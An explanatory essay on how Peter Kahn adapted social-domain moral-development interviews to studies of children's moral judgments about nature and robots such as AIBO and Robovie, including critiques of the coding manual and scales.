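# How Peter Kahn adapted moral-development interviews to the study of robots

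## Where did Kahn's interview method come from?

Peter H. Kahn Jr. is a psychologist at the University of Washington who studies how people, mostly children, reason about right and wrong. He took his interview method from social domain theory, an account of moral development that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues developed from the 1970s onward. In the 1990s Kahn interviewed children in Houston, Lisbon and the Brazilian Amazon about pollution and wildlife, and in the 2000s he and his colleagues began asking similar questions about robots. Much of this work concerns *moral standing*. A thing has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, not only because its treatment affects others, such as an owner.

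### Hitting and dress codes

A young child asked whether it is all right to hit a classmate, or to wear clothes that the school's dress code forbids, will probably say no to both. To find out whether children see the two acts differently, Turiel went on to ask whether each would be all right if the school had no rule against it, or in another country where everybody does it. Children tend to change their answer about the clothes but not about the hitting, and when asked why hitting is wrong, they usually mention the pain of the child who was hit.

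Social domain theory explains this by holding that people sort social matters into three kinds from early childhood. *In the orchard* (Severson and Kahn, 2010) defines them much as Turiel does. Moral judgments apply across contexts, do not depend on rules, and appeal to fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgments vary with the culture, depend on rules or authority, and appeal to the shared practices that keep a social system running. Personal judgments express a person's own preferences and interests. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), a dissertation that Kahn supervised, cites research across diverse cultures in which children as young as three distinguished moral violations from conventional ones.

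Out of the follow-up questions came a test with three conditions. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, a study in which children watched an experimenter put a robot in a closet, give its standard form:

1. *Prescription.* The person judges that the act is not all right.
2. *Generalizability.* The person holds to that judgment for people in another country, even if that is how they do things there.
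3. *Moral justification.* The person backs the judgment with a reason of harm, fairness or justice.

An answer that passes all three counts as *moral obligatory reasoning*. Some studies add a question about rules or laws to these core three.

Shen argues that the first question is not enough, using earlier interviews about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. In those interviews, researchers took "not OK" answers about hitting AIBO or throwing it away as a sign that AIBO had moral standing. But a child could give the same answer because a parent would be angry, or because it is wasteful to wreck expensive electronics. The generalizability question can detect the concern about a parent's anger, at least if that anger depends on a local rule. It can't detect the concern about waste, because wrecking AIBO would be just as wasteful in another country. To detect that concern, the interviewer needs to know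 the child's reason.

The reason is not enough by itself either, because a child may know that an act hurts and still accept it. Nucci and Turiel (2009), in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, found that at least half of the children in every age group they interviewed claimed a right to hit back at someone who had hit them first.

Severson and Kahn applied this test in their orchard study. They interviewed forty children of farm workers in Washington State, half in second grade and half in fifth. One question was whether it is all right for a person to go into an orchard while someone else is spraying pesticide. All forty said it was not. When asked about a faraway place where most people do go in, all 39 who answered still said it was not all right. But only 33 of those 39 children (85%) met all the criteria. Since all 39 had met the first two, the other six must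 have given reasons that did not qualify.

### From Piaget's interviews to Turiel's

The practice of asking children "why?" and following up on their answers goes back to Jean Piaget. Researchers in this tradition call the format a structural-developmental interview. It is semi-structured, with probes meant to uncover how a person's judgments fit together. Piaget also presented a theory in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, the theory holds that young children start by rigidly accepting what authorities dictate and later grow out of it.

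Lawrence Kohlberg, who began his own research in 1958, extended the idea into a sequence of six stages. In his scheme, people only gradually learn to distinguish morality from preference, prudence, obedience, and the norms of their society. A person at stage 4 still equates what is right with what society's conventions demand, and only at stage 5 separates the two and reasons from principles of fairness. On this view, a seven-year-old has no moral judgment distinct from a sense of the rules.

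Turiel had been Kohlberg's student, and his break with Kohlberg's theory came from trying to explain the step from stage 4 to stage 5. According to Nucci and Turiel, that step did not consist in separating morality from convention, and children as young as four already separated them. The ability therefore could not be the achievement of a mature stage that many adults never reach. Turiel replaced the single sequence of stages with separate lines of development for moral, conventional and personal thinking, each growing out of a different sort of social experience.

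Nucci and Turiel reject two conclusions that critics drew. The first was that anything present at age four must be inborn. They answer that children have a great deal of social experience in their first four years, which seems right. The second was that a theory focused on what stays the same across ages can't explain development, so one might as well keep Piaget's and Kohlberg's stages. Their reply to this is weaker: they grant that nobody had yet fully worked out a developmental sequence for the moral domain, but argue that this is no reason to return to a sequence the evidence contradicts. In their own later interviews, they did find a pattern with age, though an odd one. In one story, a bus passenger unknowingly drops a ten-dollar bill. Eight-year-olds mostly denied that the finder had a right to keep it, and so did sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, but more than half of the fourteen-year-olds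 thought the finder did.

Kahn's 1992 article, *Children's Obligatory and Discretionary Moral Judgments*, distinguished obligatory moral acts, such as not stealing, from discretionary ones. Giving one's lunch to a hungry stranger is discretionary because it is good, but a person who keeps the lunch has violated no duty. Interview questions must be worded to separate the two. A child is likely to answer yes to "Is it good to share?" in either case, while "Is it all right not to share?" shows whether the child sees sharing as an obligation. Ruckert (2014), in *Children's Environmental and Moral Conceptions of Protecting an Endangered Animal*, another dissertation from Kahn's laboratory, also counts the 1992 article among the evidence that children reason about other people's welfare before they reason about justice.

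### For our sake or the fish's

Everything so far concerns what people owe each other. When Kahn turned to nature, he met a difficulty that the three criteria were not designed to handle.

For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, Kahn and Friedman (1995) interviewed 72 children in Houston, in grades 1, 3 and 5, and asked them, among other things, about throwing garbage into a river. Most of the children judged that polluting a waterway violates a moral obligation. One child objected that homeless people drink from rivers and could die of the dirt. That answer can meet all three conditions, but the obligation about the river is owed to the people who drink from it, not to the river itself. Another child gave a different kind of reason, one that appeals to what the fishes themselves want: "they want to live freely, just like we live freely".

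Kahn called the first kind of reason anthropocentric, or human-centred, and the second biocentric, or nature-centred, because it appeals to the standing of nature apart from its value to humans. The criteria can establish only that someone sees an obligation. To learn whether that person grants moral standing to a fish, an interviewer also has to look at whose welfare or rights their reason mentions. The same is true for a robot, where the human whose interests might explain the obligation is usually the owner.

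In 1997 Kahn published interviews with schoolchildren about the oil spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in 1989. The case was useful because a spill harms several parties at once, and he could ask about marine animals in particular. Ruckert reports that 78% of seven-year-olds and 95% of ten-year-olds said it would matter to them if the spill harmed an endangered species of fish. Only 13% of the children gave a nature-centred reason for why it would matter, meaning one that put the animals' own interests first, and 26% gave such a reason when asked about a moral obligation not to harm marine life.

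When children did give such reasons, they often compared animals with people. One child said that "fish and animals have a right to live just like we do". Another suggested that animals "could be people if they could talk", a remark that takes on a different meaning when applied to a machine that can talk. Kahn (2007), in *Children, Nature and Moral Development*, distinguishes two versions of this comparison. In the isomorphic version, a child finds the same morally important feature in both parties, such as a wish for freedom, and applies the same principle to both. In the transmorphic version, the child admits a difference and reasons across it. For example, a fifth-grader noted that fish have no noses, but thought they had scales to breathe with and so needed the same respect. Kahn insists that the isomorphic version is not personification, since the child does not mistake the fish for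 a little person.

Across the studies of the 1990s, only about 4% of children reasoned in nature-centred ways, and such reasoning rarely appeared before the age of ten or twelve. It was also rare among children on the Rio Negro in the Amazon, who lived far closer to the land than children in Houston. This was puzzling, since preschoolers plainly care about animals. Severson and Kahn suspected that the interview questions were responsible. Every scenario included people, and children may have focused on them and overlooked everything else.

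To remedy this, they used a story in which aliens come to an earth with no humans and destroy the pets, wild animals, orchards and forests. Between 75% and 87% of the farm workers' children said that each of these acts was not all right, and 90% of the children gave nature-centred reasons. The same children also answered an older type of question, about a person who pours leftover pesticide into an irrigation ditch. Nearly all of them said this was wrong too, mostly because of the danger to people. The table compares the reasons of the 36 children who judged both kinds of act wrong.

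| Nature-centred reason | Aliens harm nature | Person pollutes a ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value of nature | 92% | 6% |
| Justice, rights or freedom for nature | 39% | 3% |

Such a large gap between two answers from the same child is hard to attribute to an unusual sample, but its cause is less clear. The alien story removes the humans, but it also names the victims, whereas the ditch question doesn't specify who or what is harmed. In her own study, Ruckert asked 52 children, aged seven and ten, about humans killing the gray wolf, an endangered species in Washington State. Even seven-year-olds gave nature-centred reasons, although this scenario included people, which suggests that having a specific animal victim explains much of the gap. Children's reasoning may also have changed over time. Jarrett (2011), in *Children's moral judgments about environmental harm*, describes a study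 by Karen Hussar and Jared Horvath in which many young children in the northeastern United States gave such reasons, and the two researchers speculate about the role of growing attention to environmental initiatives.

Severson and Kahn do not claim that either wording is the right one. They also concede that children might picture the aliens as people, which would bring human concerns in again. I would add nothing to that except

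 that a percentage from such an interview means little without the question that produced it. Kahn and colleagues later moved the alien story to an earth populated only by robots.

### Is there a line to draw?

All of this assumes that moral rules differ from conventional ones, and that the three criteria can distinguish them. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller disputed that in *Culture and Moral Development* (1987). They compared people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar with people in Chicago, and found that the Indian participants treated many rules about food, dress and ritual as binding on everyone and impossible for anyone to change. One case was a widow eating fish, which looks like a matter of custom to an American but counted as a moral matter under the generalizability test.

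Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. People who believe that a widow's meal injures her dead husband's spirit object to it because they think it does harm. Social domain theorists call such beliefs informational assumptions, and the orchard study includes an example. The children unanimously condemned exposure to pesticide, but 84% accepted its use in the orchards where they lived. Some thought of their families' income. Others cared just as much about people's health but mistakenly believed that staying indoors kept them safe.

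The reply works well when people name a victim. When they don't, it risks treating every taboo as a harm by assuming an unseen victim. Some moral reasons also don't concern injury. In their study of American Protestants, Jensen and McKenzie divided moral reasoning into the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, and only the first fits obviously into social domain theory. This is a serious objection to a general theory of morality, but it is less serious for Kahn. Someone who thinks it impious to strike a robot may have a moral reason, but that reason does not make the robot matter for its own sake.

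Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged the moral/conventional distinction in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They argued that researchers had relied on schoolyard cases, and that people respond differently to cases involving adults. They asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many who condemned the whipping on a modern ship accepted it on a ship three hundred years ago, so their judgment did not generalize across time even though the act caused plain physical harm.

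Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza reran a modified version of the study in *The Morality of Harm* (2009), this time asking for explanations. People who saw an injustice or a violation of rights in the harm largely kept the same verdict across settings. This saves the theory but amends it, since harm alone is no longer enough. It also strengthens the case for the third criterion, because without the explanations nobody could have distinguished a participant who thought the flogging unjust from one who thought it a fair punishment.

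The dispute is partly about how to define morality. Killen and Smetana (2015) begin their review of the field with the competing definitions, and Audun Dahl argued in 2023 that psychologists should state theirs openly. He proposed defining morality as obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice. Under that definition the third criterion is a stipulation, so findings like Shweder's cannot refute it, but evidence can still bear on whether people treat those concerns differently from custom. An earlier defence, Killen and Dahl's *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* (2021), gives the example of an American student who insisted that free speech applied in high schools, which led to a Supreme Court ruling in 1969. People do sometimes reason their way to rejecting the rules around them, and the generalizability question is meant to detect that capacity.

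The sailor example still leaves a practical problem with that question. A participant who says an act would be all right in a faraway country may think custom determines whether it is all right, or may imagine that the people there, and whatever they are hitting, are different in some morally relevant way.

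## What does a robot interview ask?

The early interviews were about AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500 and that could find and kick a ball by itself. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (published in brief in 2004 and in full in 2006), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues let 80 children play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. The children ranged in age from not quite three to just over six. An interviewer asked them questions while they played. To keep each session to 45 minutes, only half of the children got the moral questions, such as whether it was OK for the interviewer to hit AIBO or to leave it alone for a week.

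The children's answers about the two dogs hardly differed. Averaged over the moral questions, 63% gave answers that counted as granting AIBO moral standing, against 67% for the stuffed dog. But the children behaved very differently towards the two dogs. They tried to get AIBO to respond 683 times, for instance by putting a ball in front of it and telling it to kick, compared with 180 times for the stuffed dog. They hit, threw or otherwise mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times.

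Kahn and colleagues concluded that the children clearly distinguished AIBO from the stuffed dog. That seems right, but it makes the moral answers harder to interpret. Children who say it is not OK to hit a stuffed dog, but also thump it on the floor, may only be repeating a rule about hitting that they have heard from adults. Gentleness with AIBO does not prove moral regard either, because a child who is wary of something is less likely to throw it. Children startled at AIBO or backed away from it 143 times, and did so once with the stuffed dog.

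### The trouble with the garbage question

Melson and colleagues (2009) compared the robot dog AIBO with a live dog. In their study, 86% of children granted moral standing to the live dog and 76% granted it to AIBO.

Kahn, who had worked on that study too, came to doubt the measure. Two of its five moral questions asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage, or to destroy it, if the child no longer liked it. Kahn and colleagues had already pointed out in 2012 that a child might answer "not OK" to either question out of the dislike of waste that Shen describes. Comparing AIBO with a live dog doesn't expose the problem, because the measure counts a "not OK" the same way whether the child is concerned for the dog or doesn't want to waste the money spent on AIBO.

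They suspected that poor measures also explained why their results on AIBO were so inconsistent. In an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 postings on AIBO discussion forums, members attributed mental states to AIBO in 60% of the postings but affirmed that it had moral standing in only 12%. I think much of that gap arose simply because nobody had asked the members about moral standing. We can't tell from a posting about a robot's new trick whether the writer thinks it would be OK to destroy the robot.

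People can answer "not OK" for reasons other than waste. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants judged the abuse of more and less lifelike robots. With the least lifelike robot, they argued about property and about whether the machine could feel anything. With a humanoid, they talked about what the abuse revealed about the abuser's character. Someone can give that reason and still see the robot as a mere object.

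### Fifteen minutes with Robovie

The central act in the 2012 Robovie study is putting a robot in a closet. This does not damage or waste the robot, so its owner loses nothing, and a child who objects must have some other reason.

Robovie is a humanoid robot with two arms and a wheeled base, built at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Japan. Ninety children, thirty each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with it in a Seattle laboratory. A hidden operator controlled what it said and did. The researchers scripted the session so that children might see Robovie as a social being before anything bad happened to it. Robovie greeted the child by name, shook hands and explained the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from, and the experimenter conceded. It asked the child to move a ball out of its way, and it complimented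 the child's shoes but got their colour wrong. Then the two played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie objected that this was not fair, since it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there."

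The script therefore includes appeals to fairness and psychological harm, which both count as moral reasons under the third criterion. A child who later gave one of these reasons may have thought of it independently or borrowed it from Robovie. But the children had also heard the opposite case from an adult in charge of the room.

### The closet questions

The first experimenter then interviewed the child for about 50 minutes. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2010), in *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study*, give the questions in order. The interview began with the closet:

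1. Was it all right or not all right to put Robovie in there?
2. Why, or why not?
3. Robovie said that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared. Did it really feel that way?
4. Suppose that in New Guinea "people put robots like Robovie in closets all the time". Would it be all right for a person there to do it?

A child's reason for objecting shows whether the child objected for Robovie's sake or merely found the experimenter rude. Interviewers ask about feelings to check whether the child believed Robovie's protest, and about New Guinea to rule out objections that depend on local custom.

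In answer to the New Guinea question, some children said it would be all right there if the robot was used to being put in closets. These children were assuming that custom changes how the robot feels, not that custom decides what is right. Interviewers asked for a reason at this point only when a child seemed unsure of the answer or the question, and the manual told coders not to code the reason. For most children, then, there is no way to tell which of the two they meant.

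The interviewer next asked similar questions about stopping Robovie's turn in the game, including whether the child agreed with Robovie's complaint that this was unfair. The interviewer then asked about putting another person in the closet and stopping that person's turn, and finally about putting a broom in the closet. The answers about the person show how children judge the same treatment when the victim's moral standing is not in doubt. The answers about the broom rule out the possibility that children would object to putting anything in a closet after such a scene.

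These comparisons worked well. 98% of the children said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it was all right to put a broom there. 54% said it would not be all right to put Robovie in the closet. The comparison with the person isn't quite even, however, because the children had watched Robovie plead but only imagined the person.

Of the children interviewed, 54% objected to putting a robot in the closet, and 47% still objected when the interviewer set the question in New Guinea. Only 31% met all three criteria for moral obligatory reasoning.

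More children (73%) objected to stopping Robovie's turn, and 88% agreed with its complaint. So at least 15% agreed that stopping the turn was unfair without saying that it was not all right. It is easy to agree with a complaint that the interviewer has just repeated, so I would put more weight on the 73%. Even that figure may partly reflect the children's own interests, since the interruption had ended their game too. Interviewers had a reminder in the manual that the question is about injustice, not the rudeness of interrupting, but the children did not hear it.

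### Owners, voters and aliens

A long middle part of the interview covered Robovie's mind and friendship. Sixty per cent of the children said that Robovie had feelings, and 77% said that it could be their friend. When asked whether it was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no, and one child said it was "half living, half not". The interviewer then returned to moral questions, asking what Robovie was entitled to.

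Two of the questions were whether a person can own Robovie and whether a person can sell it. Kahn and colleagues drew on the animal rights literature, in particular the philosopher Tom Regan, for the idea that if something matters for its own sake, perhaps nobody should be able to treat it as property. Only 14% of the children said that a person could not own Robovie, and 11% that a person could not sell it. But people own and sell dogs, and many owners would still say that a dog matters for its own sake. The interviewer also asked whether, when it came to owning, Robovie was most like a human, a dog, a computer or a broom. The answers help distinguish between children who said that a person could own Robovie, since one might have chosen the dog and another the broom.

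The questions about voting and pay rest on a different comparison, with prisoners, who keep the right not to be tortured but may lose the right to vote or to earn a fair wage. A child could therefore deny Robovie a vote and still think that hurting the robot is wrong. Nine-year-olds cannot vote either, but they have moral standing. A third of the children thought Robovie should be allowed to vote in a presidential election, and 42% thought it should be paid if it taught people about coral all day.

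The interviewer challenged the children's answers to these questions. If a child said Robovie should be able to vote, the interviewer objected that robots are just machines. If the child said it should not, the interviewer replied that a president's decisions could affect Robovie. On pay, the interviewer asked every child to suppose that Robovie wanted to buy its own aquarium, and asked those who had opposed paying Robovie whether it would be right to call that unfair. These counter-probes are meant to show whether a child keeps a judgment after hearing an objection, and they also draw out the child's reasoning. One child in Kahn and colleagues' manual argued that humans had built Robovie, so "his existence should be payment enough". Another reasoned that programmers could make Robovie love its subject, and then nobody would need to pay it.

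The last group of moral questions used the story that Severson and Kahn had developed for their orchard interviews. Aliens come to an Earth without humans, "not even you and me", and find Robovie. They shut it in a warehouse for a few years, then make it their personal maid, then sell it to other aliens. In a final variant, they crush it and recycle the material. After each step, the interviewer asked whether this was all right, and why. Because the story has no humans, a child cannot be objecting on behalf of an owner or of people who might have enjoyed Robovie's company.

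The table gives the children's answers to 14 questions about Robovie as percentages of each age group. The researchers later combined these questions into a moral scale.

| Question | Answer counted | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting Robovie in the closet | Not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Reason for that answer | Fairness to Robovie or its well-being | 47 | 53 | 33 | 44 |
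| Closet, in New Guinea | Not all right | 47 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Stopping Robovie's turn | Not all right | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Robovie's complaint of unfairness | Agree | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| Stopping a turn, in New Guinea | Not all right | 60 | 83 | 53 | 66 |
| Can a person own Robovie? | No | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Can a person sell Robovie? | No | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Should Robovie vote? | Yes | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
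| Should Robovie receive pay? | Yes | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Aliens store it in a warehouse | Not all right | 87 | 80 | 50 | 72 |
| Aliens make it their maid | Not all right | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
| Aliens sell it | Not all right | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| Aliens crush it | Not all right | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

Only 11% of the children said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said it was not all right for aliens to do so. Taking humans out of the story may have made it easier to think about Robovie's own interests. But the two questions also differed in other ways. "Can a person sell Robovie?" might be about what is possible or legal, while the alien question is about what is all right. The aliens also never bought Robovie, so a child might object that it isn't theirs to sell. By that point in the story, the aliens had also locked Robovie up and put it to work.

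The question about the crusher raises the same difficulty as the earlier question about garbage. A child might object to crushing a working robot because it is wasteful, even on a planet with no people.

On all 14 questions, the fifteen-year-olds gave the counted answer less often than either younger group. The nine- and twelve-year-olds did not differ from each other in any consistent direction. Kahn and colleagues resist concluding that children grow out of a mistake about robots, partly because they had no adult group and adolescents might be the most sceptical people of any age. They could also have cited the last four rows, where about half of the fifteen-year-olds still objected to what the aliens did.

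### When Robovie is at fault

In all these questions, Robovie is the possible victim. For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn's group reversed the roles and had Robovie treat participants unfairly. Forty undergraduates each met Robovie in a similar 15-minute session, with bonsai trees in place of coral. Each then played a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items within two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie always announced that the participant had found only five.

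If participants objected, Robovie told them it never made mistakes like that and that they had seemed nervous. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

The interview changed with the roles. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) has no New Guinea question, no questions about pay and no aliens. It is clear enough that cheating someone out of a prize is wrong, but who deserves the blame is an open question. The interviewer therefore asked questions relevant to blame, such as whether Robovie was conscious, whether it had free will, and whether the participant could forgive it for doing something upsetting. Participants also rated how responsible and how accountable Robovie was on scales from 1 to 7. The comparison entities were now a human who did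 the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change.

The interviewer still asked about voting, owning and selling, but now asked whether it would be all right for a person to own or sell Robovie, which is clearer than asking whether a person "can" do so.

Of the forty students, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine. The script may also have raised these ratings, because Robovie told some participants who kept objecting that it was responsible for making the judgment. They heard this shortly before an interviewer asked them how responsible the robot was.

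Evan Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, reports that half of the participants thought Robovie was conscious and about three-quarters said they could forgive it. He finds it curious that more people would forgive Robovie than would hold it accountable, since forgiveness implies blame. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. The forgiveness question was about a hypothetical offence, which participants could imagine as deliberate, while the accountability ratings were about the lost prize.

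Accountability also differs from moral standing. A baby matters for its own sake but is not accountable for anything, while people hold companies accountable without thinking they can suffer. The earlier analysis of AIBO forums grouped the two together, so a posting that blamed AIBO for something was counted as attributing moral standing to it. A student who blamed Robovie for the lost $20 might still not have objected to putting it in a closet.

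## How are the reasons coded and scored?

The ninety interviews about Robovie filled about 1,800 single-spaced pages of transcript. To turn these transcripts into figures such as 31%, the researchers had to classify each child's position on each act and the kind of reason the child gave. They wrote their rules in a coding manual, which Kahn and colleagues put online so that others could use and change it.

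### Building the manual

Six researchers met often over six to eight months and worked from half of the data. They read answers aloud and asked what each child was appealing to. When an interviewer pressed one child for a reason, the child said, "Because it's mean", which the group took as a general concern for another's welfare. Another child mentioned that Robovie had felt sad and scared, which is more specific. So the group made welfare a category, with an unelaborated form and a psychological one. They then thought of two more forms, physical and material, looked for them in the transcripts, and found both.

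Kahn and colleagues point out that the real process was messier. They went back and forth between philosophical ideas and the children's words, and they borrowed from older coding manuals, including the one for the preschool AIBO study. When an answer could legitimately fit more than one category, they chose based on their theory and research questions, so researchers with other interests could have sorted the same answers differently.

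The finished system has six main categories of reasons. Each category has an affirmed form, such as "he has feelings," and a negated form, such as "it has no feelings."

| Category | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Essences (what kind of thing it is) | "Because he's a robot" | "Robovie isn't alive" |
| Mental | "he has feelings too" | "a broom doesn't really have feelings" |
| Social | "he's nice and caring" | "brooms can't really interact with people that well" |
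| Conventional | "that's where it's stored" | "I don't usually give robots hugs" |
| Moral | "it's not fair that he didn't get his turn" | "you're not hurting anyone with real feelings" |
| Participant's interests | "it's never fun to be interrupted in something" | "I didn't really care" |

The moral category divides further into welfare, fairness, rights, freedom, virtue, protection from ownership, protection from discrimination, and "teleos", meaning what something is for or where it belongs. In giving moral reasons, one child called selling Robovie slavery, and others compared denying it a vote to the time when women could not vote. For the later study of the lost $20 prize, Kahn and colleagues kept the main structure but added plants and cooperation, presumably because the robot in that study talked about bonsai trees.

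Kahn's distinction between isomorphic and transmorphic reasons reappears under essences, where it applies to comparisons with people, animals and machines. The answer "if he was a human they'd pay him" is isomorphic because it equates Robovie with a person. In a transmorphic reason, a child admits a difference but still draws the comparison. The manual gives no example of one, but an answer it lists under psychological welfare fits this description well. The child granted that Robovie was just a robot, "and that's true but he has like feelings".

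Comparing Robovie with a person or a dog doesn't count toward the moral score unless the child also names a moral concern. One child said, "you wouldn't put your dog in the closet", and the manual lists this only as a comparison with an animal. If coders gave such an answer no second code, a child who saw Robovie much as people see dogs would not have been counted as giving a moral reason.

### Coding an answer

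A coder first reads the whole response and identifies the child's evaluation. For the closet question, the codes range from "all right" to "not all right", with conditional, leaning and undecided answers in between. The coder then finds the reason that supports this evaluation and gives it the most specific code available, ignoring any reasons that go against the evaluation.

The answer "I think it wasn't alright cause he felt really sad about it and scared" is coded as an evaluation of "not all right" supported by a moral reason. The moral reason is classed as welfare, and more specifically as psychological welfare. The manual also lists this sentence under mental states, as an affirmed emotion, but only the welfare code counts toward the child meeting the moral criteria.

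Another child said that Robovie "needs to listen to whoever's giving him orders". This appeal to authority is a conventional reason, and it cannot satisfy the moral criteria regardless of the child's evaluation.

A third answer is harder to score. One child said that people in New Guinea might think it was OK to put a robot in a closet, but that it wasn't necessarily OK. Asked what was immoral about it, the child said, "it's like making the robot do something against its will." The evaluation is clear, and the manual lists the reason under freedom. But coders ignored reasons given for the New Guinea question, so this one would not have counted. It might not have counted for the original closet question either, because Kahn and colleagues' article describes the qualifying reasons as fairness to Robovie or its well-being, and freedom is a separate category.

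The manual is also inconsistent about which answers are uncodable. One child objected to the aliens locking Robovie in a warehouse because it hadn't done anything to harm them, and the manual lists this under fairness. Another objected to putting a person in the closet because "they're not doing anything wrong when they're playing a game", and the manual lists this as uncodable. Yet both children seem to be saying that the victim did nothing to deserve it.

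To check that the codes did not depend on one coder's judgment, Kahn and colleagues had a second trained coder recode the data for 24 randomly chosen participants. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was .84 for evaluations and other content questions, and .76 for reasons. If the coders would have agreed on half the answers by chance, these values would mean they agreed on 92% and 88% of them.

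Researchers usually regard both values as good, and it makes sense that reasons are harder to code than evaluations. But kappa measures whether two people apply a manual in the same way, not whether the manual classifies answers correctly. For example, two well-trained coders would agree that the answer about the person playing a game is uncodable, whether or not the manual should treat it that way. The group may also have written the rules using interviews with some of the 24 participants, which would make agreement easier.

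### From 54% to 31%

Converted to counts, the closet percentages mean that 49 of the 90 children objected (54%), 42 objected in the New Guinea case (47%), 40 gave a moral reason (44%), and 28 met all three conditions (31%).

A few children must have objected to the practice in New Guinea, or given a moral reason, without plainly objecting to what happened in the laboratory. If the 42 and the 40 had all come from the 49 who objected, at least 33 children would have been in both groups (42 + 40 − 49 = 33) and so would have passed, but fewer did. A child who only leaned towards "not all right" could have given a moral reason without being scored as objecting. Or a child might have excused the experimenter, who had an interview to start, but not people who routinely put robots in closets.

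The same test reduced the figure for a person from 98% to 74%. The quarter of children who failed it probably do recognise obligations to other people. Shen suggests that the closet was a weak test, because children apply the moral criteria more consistently to physical harm than to unfairness. The coding may also have contributed. Several children objected that people "don't belong in closets" or are not meant to be there, which the manual lists under teleos. If coders accepted only fairness and well-being for the person, as they did for Robovie, these children would have failed unless they also gave one of those reasons. They could have passed under the coding in Shen's own study, which counted teleos, rights and freedom as moral reasons.

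Whichever explanation is right, the 31% for Robovie should be compared with 74%, not with 100%.

### The Moral Other Scale

The 31% comes from three questions. Kahn and colleagues also combined all 14 moral questions in the earlier table into the Moral Other Scale. A child gets one point for each answer that clearly affirms Robovie's moral standing and zero for anything else, including conditional, undecided, and missing answers. A question the interviewer forgot to ask therefore scores the same as an answer denying Robovie's standing.

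The children averaged 7.59 out of 14 on the moral scale. The nine- and twelve-year-olds together averaged 8.59 and the fifteen-year-olds 5.60, but few of the fifteen-year-olds may have scored close to their group's average. When the researchers grouped children with similar answers into clusters, 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds fell into a cluster that averaged 2.3.

To show that the 14 questions belong together, Kahn and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .89. Alpha is high when children who score on one question tend to score on the others:

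alpha = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions, 14. If a proportion p of children affirm a question, its variance is p(1 − p), and these variances add up to about 2.76. The total score has a standard deviation of 3.99, so its variance is about 15.9. This gives 14/13 × (1 − 2.76/15.9), or .89, which matches the published value.

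Some of that consistency comes from overlap between the questions. The New Guinea question repeats the closet question in another setting, and a child who thinks it was all right to put the robot in the closet is unlikely to give a moral reason against it. A general tendency to answer "not all right" would also raise alpha.

More importantly, only one of the 14 points depends on the reason a child gave, so a child could score 13 without ever giving a moral reason. One child objected that "they could probably find some other use for him", apparently meaning the aliens. The manual lists this reason as uncodable, which seems right for a complaint about waste, but the child's answer of "not all right" would still have earned a point. The coding of reasons therefore strongly affects the 31% figure but has almost no effect on the scale.

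This makes the scores of one small group hard to interpret. Eight children averaged 10.3 out of 14 on the moral scale but only 1.6 out of 4 on a similar scale for Robovie's mental states. They may have thought that Robovie deserved decent treatment whether or not it had a mind, or they may have objected to its treatment for reasons other than its own sake. The moral scale cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

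### Which way the rules push

The points below are an analysis of the manual's rules, not criticisms that other researchers have published.

When a child says that the closet would be all right in New Guinea if the robot is used to it, but not if it isn't, Kahn and colleagues tell coders to record "not all right". When a child says only that it's all right because the robot is probably used to it, coders record "all right conditional", which scores zero. Kahn and colleagues argue that nobody knows what the second child would say if the robot were not used to it, since a follow-up question might bring out a new reason for the same answer. That is fair, but the two children may hold the same view, and only the one who happens to state both halves gets credit. The rule raises the 47%, and it can raise the 31% too. The published percentages do not separate mixed answers from plain ones, so the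 size of the effect is unknown.

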